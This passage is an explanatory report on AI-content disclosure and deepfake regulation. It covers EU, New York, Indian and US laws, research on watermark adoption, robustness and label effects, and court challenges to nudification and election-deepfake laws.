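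By contrast, a New York bill, the FAIR News Act, would require both a disclaimer on news that generative AI had substantially written and a review before publication by an employee with editorial control. The Lyon editor's work would meet the review requirement, but the disclaimer would still be needed. The bill would also make news organisations tell their staff how they use AI and protect confidential sources from AI tools.

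The bill's sponsors are Senator Patricia Fahy and Assemblymember Nily Rozic, both Democrats, and several media unions support it. It was still a proposal in early December 2026, and the legislature's two-year term ends with the year, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce it in January. The word "substantially" may be the bill's hardest problem, because a reporter who uses a model to turn 20 pages of notes into a draft, and then rewrites most of it, could not be sure whether the story needs a disclaimer. A rule about what newspapers must print would also face a serious free-speech challenge.

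### The invented actor

Since 9 June 2026, New York has required anyone who produces or creates a commercial advertisement to disclose conspicuously that it contains a *synthetic performer*, if they know it does. A synthetic performer is a digital figure that gives the impression of a human performer but isn't recognisable as any real performer. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one.

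The law exempts audio advertisements and advertisements that use AI only to translate a performer's words. An advertisement for a film or game is also exempt if it uses the synthetic performer in the same way as the film or game does. Broadcasters and websites that merely carry an advertisement are not liable.

An agency making a toothpaste advertisement in which an invented woman praises the product would therefore have to add a notice. It might risk the $1,000 fine, which may well be less than it saved by not hiring a cast and crew. The law would not apply if the agency copied a famous actress instead, because viewers would recognise her. Other laws on the use of a person's likeness would have to cover that case.

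In the EU, the answer depends on the word "existing". The AI Act defines a deepfake as content that resembles "existing" persons, objects, places, entities or events, and the woman doesn't exist. The European Commission interprets the word to include anyone who could plausibly exist. This interpretation stretches the text, and the EU's Court of Justice could reject it, but it fits the law's aim of preventing deception. Even if the Court rejected it, the video might still count as a deepfake because it also shows a real product in a scene that never took place.

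Under the Commission's reading, the agency has to label the video, but the toothpaste company does not if it only commissioned the advertisement and had no control over whether or how the agency used AI. The lighter rule for creative works probably won't cover the video, because the Commission says that rule does not apply to a realistic synthetic influencer who only demonstrates a sponsored product.

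Some uses of AI in advertisements don't need a label. Under the Commission's examples, an advertiser can show a real car in front of an unlabelled AI-generated landscape, as long as the picture doesn't mislead buyers about the car. If AI makes the car itself look better than it is, the picture counts as a deepfake.

### The satirical video

If a comedy programme in the EU uses AI to make a realistic video mocking a finance minister, it must still disclose that the video is AI-generated, but can do so in a way that doesn't spoil the joke. The programme must tell viewers by the time they first see the video, so a notice in the opening titles might be enough.

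This lighter rule applies only if the satire is evident to the audience. The European Commission suggests considering exaggeration, the place of publication and what viewers expect. A sketch about a minister on a comedy channel should qualify, but a deadpan video of the minister announcing a new tax might not. If a video mixes satire with information, the ordinary labelling rule applies.

If a viewer posts a ten-second clip of the joke without the titles that carry the notice, other people could take it for real footage. The programme's makers are responsible only for the audience they could reasonably foresee, and the viewer is probably acting privately, so neither would have to add a label. The hidden mark might still be in the clip, but Article 50 doesn't require the platform to read it.

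India's rules would put a label on the clip itself because they require large platforms to check what users upload. They make no exception for satire, so the comedy programme would get the same prominent label as a fraudster's clip.

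## Does disclosure stop people from being deceived?

A hidden mark can help someone watching the fake finance minister only if the AI tool marked the video, the mark survived editing, the platform found it and showed a label, and the label changed what the viewer believed. If each step worked 80% of the time (an invented figure), independently of the others, all four would work only 41% of the time.

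### Do AI tools mark what they make?

In early 2025 most image generators did not add machine-readable marks to their pictures. Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, made pictures with 50 widely used systems and found such marks in the output of 19. Nine systems put a visible label on the picture, but five of those let users remove it, in some cases by paying for a subscription. Eight out of ten companies that ran their own models used hidden marks, but the marks were often missing from apps that other firms built on the same models.

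By September 2026, a month after the EU's marking duty began, the best-known tools were marking their output much more often. For *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) made 17 images and videos with ten popular tools, and 15 of the files carried a standard machine-readable signal. The test left out the obscure apps where marks had been rarest, so it gives little evidence of what people would find if they looked for an unmarked tool.

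People also need a way to read the marks. In August 2026 Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, and the human rights group WITNESS looked for public detectors at 13 AI companies. Seven appeared to have none, and only one of the other six had a detector that recognised every test image from its own tool. A journalist with a suspicious picture may have to try several detectors, because those from Google, OpenAI, Meta and TikTok each look for content from particular companies' tools, according to EBU Spotlight (2026).

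### Do the marks survive?

Some image watermarks survive ordinary editing well. A survey, *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), lists detection rates above 99% after common edits for SynthID, Google's watermark. But Meta's detector missed some of Meta's own images after cropping, according to a Reuters analysis from July cited by EBU Spotlight.

Deliberate attempts to remove a watermark succeed more often, but how often varies widely with the watermark and the attack. The developers of *SERUM* (2026), a research watermark, tested it with a detector set to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked images. The detector found the mark in more than 99% of images after the milder attacks, about 90% after stronger ones and 58% after the harshest. Other watermarks did much worse against the harsher attacks.

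Even when an attack removes a watermark, it can leave signs of tampering. *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough* (2026) examined 750 images after removal attempts. Only one met all three conditions: its watermark was gone, it still closely matched the original, and it escaped a detector that looks for signs of tampering. A platform could use such a detector to pick out images for closer review, but it couldn't safely label them automatically, because harmless processing can leave similar traces.

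Marks in text are far weaker. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) reports that Google has marked Gemini's text since 2024 and that Anthropic marks everything written by Claude models released after 2 August 2026. Anthropic says its mark survives light editing but not a complete rewrite. Tests of the published method behind both companies' systems support this. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) reports that after 59 texts with a detectable mark were reworded, the mark could be found in only one. The detector also flagged 10 of 184 reworded texts that had never carried a mark. At that rate, a teacher who checked 200 honest essays would wrongly suspect about 11 students.

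Nemecek and colleagues found that watermark detection was near chance on computer code, where a model has few equally good words to choose between. They also point out that outsiders can't test the systems Google and Anthropic have deployed. A regulator would have to demand access or take the companies' word for how well the watermarks work.

### Do platforms keep the marks and show them?

Testers have checked whether platforms label AI content by posting some themselves. In 2025, The Washington Post uploaded a video to eight major platforms with a marker in the file identifying it as AI-generated. According to a copy of the Post's article in the AI Incident Database, only YouTube disclosed that the video was AI-generated, in a description that viewers had to open. All eight platforms removed the marker. Indicator ran a larger test that October and repeated it in March 2026, and Rijsbosch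 and colleagues ran theirs in September.

| Test | What the testers posted | Share that got a label |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Post, 2025 | A marked video on eight platforms | One platform of eight |
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 posts on five platforms | 33%; the best platform, Pinterest, reached 55% |
| Indicator, March 2026 | More than 200 images and videos on five platforms | From 14% on Instagram to 67% on LinkedIn and Pinterest |
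| Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 | 17 files on four platforms, 59 uploads in all | 61%; from 41% on X to 82% on Instagram |

The trend is upward, but the testers used different tools and platforms, which probably explains part of Instagram's jump from 14% to 82%. Many of the remaining failures look fixable. IPTC, a standards body for news media, notes that in March LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything made with OpenAI's models. Instagram recognised some Meta AI pictures that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube missed.

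Rijsbosch and colleagues found that platforms still strip most provenance metadata after upload, though watermarks that Google's and OpenAI's detectors can read generally survived. If a user downloads a labelled video from one platform and posts it on another, the second platform may have much less evidence of how the video was made.

The uploaders in these tests left every mark in place. To check real posts, Rijsbosch and colleagues also searched the four platforms for words such as "flood", "war" and "trump", and examined 400 of the results by hand. They identified 43 deepfakes, of which 14 (33%) carried a platform's label, about half the rate for the test uploads. Some of the people who posted them may have removed the marks or used tools that add none.

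The sample is small, and the researchers probably missed the most convincing fakes. But the deepfakes in their wider sample, which included posts found with AI-related search words, were widely seen, with a median of 160,000 views. Viewers could also overlook the labels that did exist, since 40% of Instagram's labels appeared only in the post's description.

### Do labels change what people believe?

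Disclosure reduces deception a little. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 7,579 Americans. Each participant saw a social media post containing a misleading AI-generated image, with or without a label, and later rated how much they believed its claim.

In the first experiment, the label "AI-generated" reduced belief by 0.14 standard deviations, enough to move a typical viewer from the 50th percentile of belief to about the 44th. The label "Manipulated" had about twice the effect, at 0.27. In the second experiment, the largest reduction was 0.34, for a label stating that the image was AI-generated and could mislead people.

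The plain AI label had no significant effect on whether people said they would share the post. Fakes spread through sharing, and people share things for reasons other than believing them. The labels "manipulated" and "false" did reduce sharing intentions in the first experiment. Disclosure laws mostly require the weaker kind of label, which describes how the content was made. A tool can add that label automatically, without anyone having to judge whether the post is misleading.

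Disclosing that AI wrote an argument may have almost no effect on how persuasive it is. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (2026), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. The messages shifted support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label changed that shift by about a tenth of a point compared with no label, and the data are consistent with a true difference of up to two points either way.

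This result is weaker evidence against labels than it seems. The researchers had corrected factual errors in the messages, and an accurate argument doesn't become worse because a machine wrote it. They had also chosen issues on which few people hold strong views, and described the AI as an expert. Other experiments have had different results. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, cites one in which people found arguments significantly less persuasive when a label attributed them to AI. Still, opponents of a campaign that floods a debate with well-written AI messages can't count on a label to weaken it much.

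### Can people ignore a video they know is fake?

*The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) tested a much stronger warning than any platform uses. Before the video started, participants read that it had "been identified and flagged as a deepfake". They then watched a fictional official admit to taking a bribe or, in the third experiment, a fictional vegan influencer admit to eating meat. The table shows how many judged the person guilty and gave the video as a reason.

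| Experiment | Deepfake, no warning | Deepfake, specific warning | Real video with the confession drowned out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: official, 175 people | Not tested | 53% | 12% |
| 2: official, 275 people | 86% | 47% | 10% |
| 3: influencer, 223 people | 88% | 56% | Not tested |

The warning cut the share of viewers who relied on the fake confession by 30 to 40 percentage points where a comparison with unwarned viewers was possible. But about half the warned viewers still relied on it. In the first experiment, even of those who agreed that the video was fake, 54% used it as evidence of guilt.

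The groups were small, with only 34 people seeing the specific warning in the second experiment. The characters were fictional, so some participants may have treated the video as part of a story, much as a filmgoer considers the villain guilty while knowing that an actor plays him. The effect on a real politician's reputation could be smaller, or it could be larger because a label in the corner of a phone screen is much easier to miss than a full sentence before the video.

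In the second experiment, falsely telling viewers that the real video was a deepfake cut the share who relied on it to judge the official guilty from 90% to 66%. A corrupt official could therefore gain by persuading people that genuine footage is fake, and a platform that mislabels the footage would help him.

### What disclosure costs an honest newspaper

Readers trust news less when it is labeled as AI-generated. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) found that the label lowered American and British readers' belief in headlines, even those that were true or written by humans, because readers assumed that AI had produced the entire article. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports a British experiment in which a label made an article about a policy seem less accurate but had no significant effect on support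 for the policy.

*Unspectacular Feed* (2026) cites research by Li and Lu in which readers trusted news organisations that used AI-generated images less than those that used photographs. Readers reacted better when the organisation said it had used AI to protect someone's privacy than when it said it had done so to save money.

A newspaper therefore loses some trust by disclosing its use of AI, and a fake news site can avoid that loss by saying nothing. Most newspapers in Europe can avoid it too, because text that an editor has reviewed is exempt from labelling. Where a label is compulsory, Li and Lu's result suggests that publishers should explain what they used AI for. Readers who learn that AI translated an interview and an editor checked it have less reason to assume that AI invented the interview.

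### Do labels make everything else look real?

If people expect platforms to label AI content, they may treat an unlabelled post as genuine. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) tested this in *That's another doom I haven't thought about* with 1,354 people in the United States and the EU. Participants judged news posts that paired true or false claims with AI-generated or human-made pictures. Some saw the posts with AI labels, and others saw them without.

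People correctly rejected 84.9% of false claims illustrated with AI pictures when the pictures were labelled, and 82.1% when they weren't. But people who saw labels became more likely to believe false claims illustrated with ordinary photographs, and less likely to believe true claims illustrated with labelled AI pictures. Overall, they were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones than people who saw no labels.

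The harm was small, and Altay and Gilardi found no such spillover for headlines. But the effect makes sense, because labels show how a picture was made and viewers want to know whether the claim is true. For example, an old photograph of a flood with a false date misleads viewers but needs no AI label.

How much an absent label should reassure anyone depends on how many AI posts get one. As an illustration, suppose that 200 of 1,000 posts are AI-made, that no real post gets a label by mistake, and that platforms label 30% of the AI posts:

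- Labelled AI posts: 30% of 200 = 60
- Unlabelled AI posts: 200 − 60 = 140
- All unlabelled posts: 1,000 − 60 = 940
- Chance that an unlabelled post is AI-made: 140 ÷ 940 = 14.9%

Without any labels, the chance that a post is AI-generated would be 20%, so a viewer learns very little from the missing label. If platforms labelled 90% of the AI posts, 20 would remain among 820 unlabelled ones, and the chance would fall to 2.4%. It would then be fairly reasonable for viewers to assume that an unlabelled post is free of AI.

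Now suppose that 10 of the 200 AI posts are deliberate frauds whose makers avoid every mark.

| Share of AI posts labelled | Unlabelled posts | Chance that an unlabelled post is AI-made | Chance that it is one of the 10 frauds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 20% | 1.0% |
| 30% | 940 | 14.9% | 1.1% |
| 90% | 820 | 2.4% | 1.2% |

Better labelling adds labels to harmless AI posts but not to frauds, so an unlabelled post is slightly more likely to be fraudulent than before. A viewer who relaxes because 90% of AI content now has a label is also less likely to suspect the fraud.

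### Whom a disclosure rule reaches

Disclosure works best on people who aren't trying to deceive anyone. Someone who uses a popular tool to make a realistic picture of a flooded airport as a joke will usually leave the mark in the file. If the platform reads the mark and labels the picture, strangers who see it will know that AI made it. Disclosure also works on advertising agencies and other businesses that have a reputation to protect and can be fined. Much confusion online probably starts with such people, so getting them to disclose helps reduce it.

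Disclosure can also catch people who make fakes with whatever tool is on their phone and don't think about whether it marks its output. It should catch more of them as more tools add marks, and a fake that one of them posts before an election could still get a label in time.

Someone determined to deceive can choose an open-weight model that adds no watermark, or try to remove the watermark, and will leave out any visible label the law requires. In late 2025, an unlabelled TikTok video with what sounded like President Trump berating his cabinet drew more than 3 million views within days, according to a report carried by The Star (2025). At the time, platforms relied largely on creators to disclose such fakes.

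Platforms could reach more of these posts by looking for signs of AI in the content. Rijsbosch and colleagues report that the share of new posts with labels rose sharply after YouTube introduced an internal detection system in May 2026. Such systems make mistakes, so YouTube lets creators remove labels based only on its own detection. Dishonest creators can use this option to remove correct labels.

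### Marking what is real

The best response to these problems is to mark authentic content instead of AI-generated content. Cameras can attach the same kind of signed record that AI tools use, and news agencies can pass it on to readers. *Dream machine* (2026) reports that the Associated Press and Reuters already preserve such records, and that Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, has suggested "fingerprinting real media". YouTube has begun showing a "captured with a camera" notice on some videos.

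Fraudsters benefit from removing a label that identifies an image as AI-generated, but gain nothing by removing one that shows it was taken by a camera, which honest photographers want to keep. Camera labels would be especially useful to a news agency when a government dismisses its genuine pictures of a massacre as AI-generated.

A signature still doesn't prove that the caption is true or that nobody staged the scene. According to *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026), someone can also strip a genuine record, alter the picture and sign it with a false record, so viewers have to know whether to trust the signer. The platforms that strip AI marks strip these records too.

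Pictures without a signature are harder to judge. Suppose cameras had signed 10% of the 800 real posts among the illustration's 1,000. An unsigned post would have a 22% chance of being AI-made, hardly more than the 20% for all posts, so viewers would learn almost nothing from the missing signature. If cameras had signed 90%, the chance would be 71%, and viewers would have good reason to be suspicious. But they would also suspect the 80 unsigned real posts, including those from people with old phones and from witnesses who removed the record because it could identify them.

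## Which fakes can be banned outright, and have the bans survived in court?

Lawmakers have banned fake nude pictures instead of requiring labels on them, because a label does much less to prevent humiliation than to prevent deception. A student whose classmates share a fake nude picture of her is humiliated even if they all know that an app made it. Some American states have also banned election deepfakes, which do their harm by deceiving people, and those bans have had more trouble in court.

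### The Take It Down Act

President Trump signed the Take It Down Act, the main US federal law on sexual deepfakes, on 19 May 2025, and its criminal provisions took effect immediately. They prohibit "knowingly publishing" real or synthetic intimate images without consent (Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *TAKE IT DOWN Act*). If the image shows an adult, prosecutors must also show that the publisher intended or caused harm and that the image was not a matter of public concern. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor.

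The law covers a fake only if a reasonable person could not tell it from a real picture, so it doesn't cover a crude cartoon. A caption saying "made with AI" probably doesn't protect someone who posts a realistic image.

The second part, in force since 19 May 2026, makes platforms remove images:

1. The victim sends the platform a signed request that identifies the image and states that the victim did not consent to its publication.
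2. The platform has 48 hours to remove the image. It must also make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies.
3. If the platform misses the deadline, the victim can report it to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, as the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) explains.
4. The FTC can seek a penalty of up to $53,088 per violation.

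Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) notes that nobody knows exactly what "reasonable efforts" means. A platform can find exact copies by comparing hashes, but cropping a picture changes its hash. The Act does not clearly require platforms to use software that can recognise a cropped copy by its appearance.

Enforcement began with warnings. According to Orrick, the FTC wrote to at least 15 leading companies shortly before the deadline. The day after the deadline, it sent warnings to 12 more companies that offered "nudify" tools, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. The FTC said these companies appeared to have no process for removal requests, but the warnings were not formal findings that any company had broken the law. Federal prosecutors in New York also announced two arrests.

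The letters also show a gap in the Act, which punishes publishing an image or failing to remove one, but not offering the tool that made it. A nudify company could apparently stay in business by adding a removal form.

### Banning the tools

Minnesota tried to close that gap with a law that took effect on 1 August 2026. According to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026), it prohibits website operators, software developers and others from letting users create realistic images of an identifiable person that show an intimate body part the original photo did not. Legislators passed it 197 to 1.

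Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot and its image tool, sued on 27 July to challenge Minnesota's nudification ban. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026) cites an estimate that Grok had generated about 3 million sexualised images. The company says its tool has "rigorous protections" against creating such images of real people. The US Justice Department supported the lawsuit, as Constantin (2026) reported in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*.

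In September Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law, reasoning that a company facing irreparable harm would not have waited until days before the start date to sue. On 2 October the federal appeals court for the region, the Eighth Circuit, suspended the law while xAI appeals. Its one-sentence order gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026), so it is unclear which of xAI's arguments persuaded the judges.

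The law's weakest point may be its *strict liability*, under which a company can be liable even if it did not know what a user was doing. Kosseff (2026), in *Musk’s Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI’s First Amendment*, expects the appeal to clarify what state of mind the Constitution requires. In 1959 the Supreme Court struck down a law that punished booksellers for stocking obscene books even if they did not know the contents. It reasoned that booksellers would stock only books they had inspected, so the public would lose access to lawful books too.

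The same reasoning could apply to an image tool. Suppose users make a million attempts to create fake nudes and the company's filters stop 99.99% of them. The state could seek up to $500,000 for each of the remaining 100 images, or $50 million in total. A cautious company might stop letting users edit photographs of people. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, condemns nudify apps but calls the law "ridiculously overbroad". Minnesota could reduce the problem by punishing only companies that know about the images or fail to take reasonable precautions.

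In May, Tech Jack Solutions (2026) reported that the European Union's digital omnibus would also ban nudifier apps, with enforcement from December. Such a ban is easy to apply to an app that advertises fake nudes, but harder to apply to a general image editor that occasionally produces one. Regulators would have to decide how good the editor's safeguards must be.

### California's two election laws

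More than half of US states have laws on election deepfakes. Most require a label, and a few ban the content. *What State AI Election Laws Mean For The 2026 Midterms* (Shapanka) finds no federal rules and no consensus among the states.

California passed two of the strictest laws on election fakes in September 2024. AB 2839 let anyone who received a "materially deceptive" election fake sue the person who distributed it. AB 2655 required large platforms to remove such fakes. Christopher Kohls, who makes political parodies, challenged both laws. He had posted a video that used an AI copy of Vice President Kamala Harris's voice to call her "the ultimate diversity hire".

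Judge John Mendez ruled against AB 2839 in August 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025) gives these main reasons:

- The law took sides, because it punished fakes that could harm a candidate but not fakes that could help one.
- It went further than the law of defamation or fraud. A fake had only to be "reasonably likely" to do harm, and people whom it had not harmed could sue.
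- California had not shown that narrower measures would fail, such as existing lawsuits, fact-checking or a ban limited to false information about when and where to vote.
- The wording was too vague. When the judge asked whether the law covered the Harris video, the state's lawyer would not take a position.

The judge accepted that protecting elections is a compelling interest. The main weakness in his ruling is his confidence in fact-checking. California's expert had testified that deepfakes are "sticky" and spread too quickly for governments to counter. Clark and Lewandowsky's experiments support the expert on stickiness, since many viewers relied on a fake confession despite a warning.

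AB 2655 failed instead because it conflicted with Section 230, a 1996 federal law that generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post and overrides conflicting state laws. The district court's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) bars California from enforcing the state law against Musk's platform X and the video site Rumble. The court did not decide whether AB 2655 also violates free speech. The Take It Down Act is less exposed to this problem because Congress passed it too and can make exceptions to Section 230.

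### Minnesota's election law is still in force

In 2023, Minnesota made it a crime to share a realistic fake of someone without their consent, within 90 days of an election, in order to injure a candidate or influence the result. No court has yet decided whether the law is constitutional.

Kohls and Mary Franson, a state legislator who had reposted the Harris video without a parody label, challenged Minnesota's law. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026) reproduces the Eighth Circuit's February decision. Kohls could not sue, because a video he labels as parody isn't realistic enough to break the law. Franson, who had voted for the law, could sue, but she had waited 16 months, too long to claim that she needed an emergency order.

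X sued separately. In December 2025 Judge Laura Provinzino found that X had not shown that the law could harm it, according to Law360's *X Corp. v. Ellison*. X then amended its complaint. Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law* reports that the state has asked the judge to dismiss the new version for the same reason.

| Law | Latest ruling | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
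| California AB 2839 | Unconstitutional; the state may not enforce it against Kohls and two other plaintiffs | California has appealed, but it is unclear whether the appeal includes this law |
| California AB 2655 | Section 230 overrides it for X and Rumble | The Ninth Circuit has had both sides' briefs since March 2026 |
| Minnesota election law | No decision on free speech | Both challenges can continue in the district court |
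| Minnesota nudify ban | On hold since October 2026 | The Eighth Circuit will decide xAI's appeal |

The appeal dates come from the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a page that Kohls's lawyers have kept updated. It listed no Ninth Circuit decision as of August 2026.

### When may an American law punish a lie?

In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against falsely claiming to have won a military medal. Anyone could check Alvarez's claim, but the Court held that a statement does not lose First Amendment protection just because it is false. The government can punish lies more easily if they cause a harm that the law has long recognised, as fraud and defamation do. Otherwise, a ban on false political speech faces strict scrutiny, a demanding test that might also apply to a ban on publishing model weights.

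The Eighth Circuit applied this rule to elections in August 2026. A Minnesota law prohibited knowingly false statements intended to stop people from voting. A campaign group sued because it wanted to argue that people on supervised release from prison could not legally vote. Judge Stras (2026), in *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Ellison*, wrote that the law failed strict scrutiny, partly because the state could tell the people concerned their rights by phone, text or email.

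That ruling is a bad sign for Minnesota's deepfake law, which the same court may eventually review. The state has two decent replies. First, the campaign group was defending a reading of the state constitution, whereas whether a candidate spoke the words in a recording is a question of fact. *Alvarez* weakens this reply, because it also concerned a checkable fact. Second, the state knows exactly who is on supervised release, but it can't know who has heard a fake recording.

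### Why bans on intimate images are easier to defend

A fake nude injures a particular person, who can complain about it, and a law against publishing it doesn't favour one side in a political debate. Most importantly, counter-speech doesn't work, because announcing that the picture is fake leaves it in circulation and may draw more people to it. A government can therefore show that a milder measure would fail, which California could not do for election fakes.

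Minnesota's Supreme Court also set a useful precedent in 2020, when it upheld a law against sharing real sexual images without consent, even under strict scrutiny. Bans on fakes are slightly harder to defend because fakes don't reveal anything private. Still, a guest on MPR News' *Minnesota Now with Nina Moini* (2026) thought Minnesota's nudify ban would probably be much easier to defend than California's election law.

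The suspension of that ban shows that a sympathetic purpose is not enough to protect a law in court. The Take It Down Act's criminal provision has a better chance of surviving because it applies to someone who knowingly publishes a particular image, whereas the Minnesota law holds a company responsible for whatever its users manage to make.

### Would a label on political satire survive?

AB 2839 allowed satire labeled as manipulated, but the label had to be so large that it would often have filled the screen. Judge Mendez ruled that the label "would kill the joke", and that forcing speakers to add even a factual statement triggers strict scrutiny when they aren't selling anything.

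California offered to drop the size requirement. The judge refused to save the law that way because the law would still have required labels on jokes but not on malicious fakes.

A legislature could fix both faults by requiring a small caption on every realistic fake of a politician. The rule would treat satirists and fraudsters alike, and the caption would not obscure the joke. But it would still force comedians to add words to a political message, so under Mendez's reasoning the state would have to prove that nothing milder would work. The state would probably lose if the audience could already see that the video was a joke, and would have a better chance if the imitation was deadpan. The EU's rule is less strict because it would let a comedy programme put the notice in its opening titles, but it would face the same test in an American court.

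New York's notice about invented actors is less likely to be struck down, since courts are more tolerant of factual disclosures in advertising. The same should be true of a hidden mark that the tool maker adds, because it does not change what the audience sees or hears.

A parody label on a post can be lost when someone else shares the video, as happened with the Harris video. Kohls marked his own post as parody, but Musk reposted the video without saying so, and users retweeted it more than 240,000 times. A caption inside the picture would have stayed with the video, but that kind of label interferes most with the satire.

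### A right to your own face and voice

A third group of laws would let people control digital copies of themselves, and would protect the famous actress whom New York's advertising rule doesn't cover. The NO FAKES Act, which members of both parties reintroduced in Congress in April 2025, would give people a federal right over realistic digital replicas of their voice or appearance, lasting up to 70 years after death. A platform that received a valid notice would have to remove the replica and use a digital fingerprint to block further copies. Anyone who sold a tool designed mainly to make unauthorised replicas could also be liable.

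The bill exempts news, commentary, satire and parody, but a platform would have to decide quickly whether a clip qualified. The bill was still a proposal in early December 2026, and it will lapse with the current Congress on 3 January.

Denmark's government proposed a similar right in 2025, as an amendment to copyright law planned to take effect on 31 March 2026. The proposal would bar anyone from publishing a realistic digital imitation of another person without consent, until 50 years after that person's death. It would exempt satire and parody, unless the imitation was seriously harmful misinformation. The final text may differ.

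Both proposals cover fakes that defame nobody, such as a singer's copied voice on a song she never recorded. That makes them broader than election laws and more useful to people who earn a living from their voice. Their breadth also gives politicians a new way to demand the removal of unflattering material.

### Wrongful removal, hidden makers and late action

The Take It Down Act gives platforms a strong incentive to remove too much. If a moderator thinks a request has only a 10% chance of being valid, and wrongly refusing a valid request would certainly bring the maximum penalty, refusing has an expected cost of about $5,300, while the post may earn the platform a few cents. The Act protects platforms that remove lawful material in good faith, and it gives the poster no formal right to appeal. The criminal part exempts matters of public concern, but the removal part has no such exception,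 so someone could use it against a news photograph of abused prisoners. Congress could add an appeal and a penalty for knowingly false requests while keeping the 48-hour deadline.

A removal duty has a major advantage over a criminal ban because it works even if nobody can identify the maker. An anonymous poster in another country has little to fear from American prosecutors, but the platform can still delete the picture. Tool bans are harder to enforce than removal duties because a foreign developer may ignore them and anyone can run an open-weight image model at home.

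Removal also comes after at least some of the harm. If a post gets half of its remaining views every 12 hours, it will have had 75% of its total views after 24 hours and about 94% after 48. Late removal still helps the victim of a fake nude, who might otherwise live with the picture for years, but it does little about an election fake once the vote is over, because later views hardly matter.

### A fake recording two days before a vote

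An anonymous account posts a recording on the Sunday morning before a Tuesday election. In it, a candidate for governor seems to accept a bribe, but an AI model generated the voice.

| Rule | Before the vote | After the vote |
|---|---|---|
| Take It Down Act | Nothing, because the recording is not an intimate image | Nothing |
| California AB 2839 | A judge could order removal, if the law were enforceable | The candidate could seek damages |
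| California AB 2655 | Platforms would have up to 72 hours to remove the recording | Little |
| Minnesota election law | It may deter people who know that the recording is fake from sharing it | Prosecutors could charge the maker, if they found one |
| NO FAKES Act, if passed | The candidate could send platforms a removal notice | The candidate could sue |
| Danish proposal | The candidate could demand removal | The candidate could seek compensation |
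| Defamation law | Almost nothing | The candidate could win damages by proving that the maker knew it was false or recklessly ignored the truth |

On the same assumption about views, a platform that removed the recording after six hours would prevent about 69% of the views before the vote, but only 20% if it took 24 hours. A court could hardly hear both sides in that time. The Eighth Circuit also objected to court orders that silence speakers just before an election, because a temporary order effectively becomes permanent once people have voted.

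Later punishment may still deter campaign staff and others who can be identified and have money to lose. In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received calls in which a fake of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting in the primary. The federal communications regulator fined the consultant behind the calls $6 million, although a state jury acquitted him of criminal charges. Both decisions came after the primary, so they could not help anyone who had missed voting because of the calls.

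Fast removal is also dangerous, because a corrupt candidate could have a genuine recording taken down until after the election, and the platform would have no quick way to tell that it was genuine. Leaving the recording up with the candidate's denial, a detector's report and a visible warning would give voters more information than removing it, though less certainty.

A ban is easier to justify if the fake voice tells supporters that the vote has moved to Wednesday. Election officials can disprove that within minutes, and the claim has no value in political debate. Judge Mendez suggested limiting California's law to false statements of this kind. The Eighth Circuit also left open the possibility of such a ban, though it would still have to pass strict scrutiny there.
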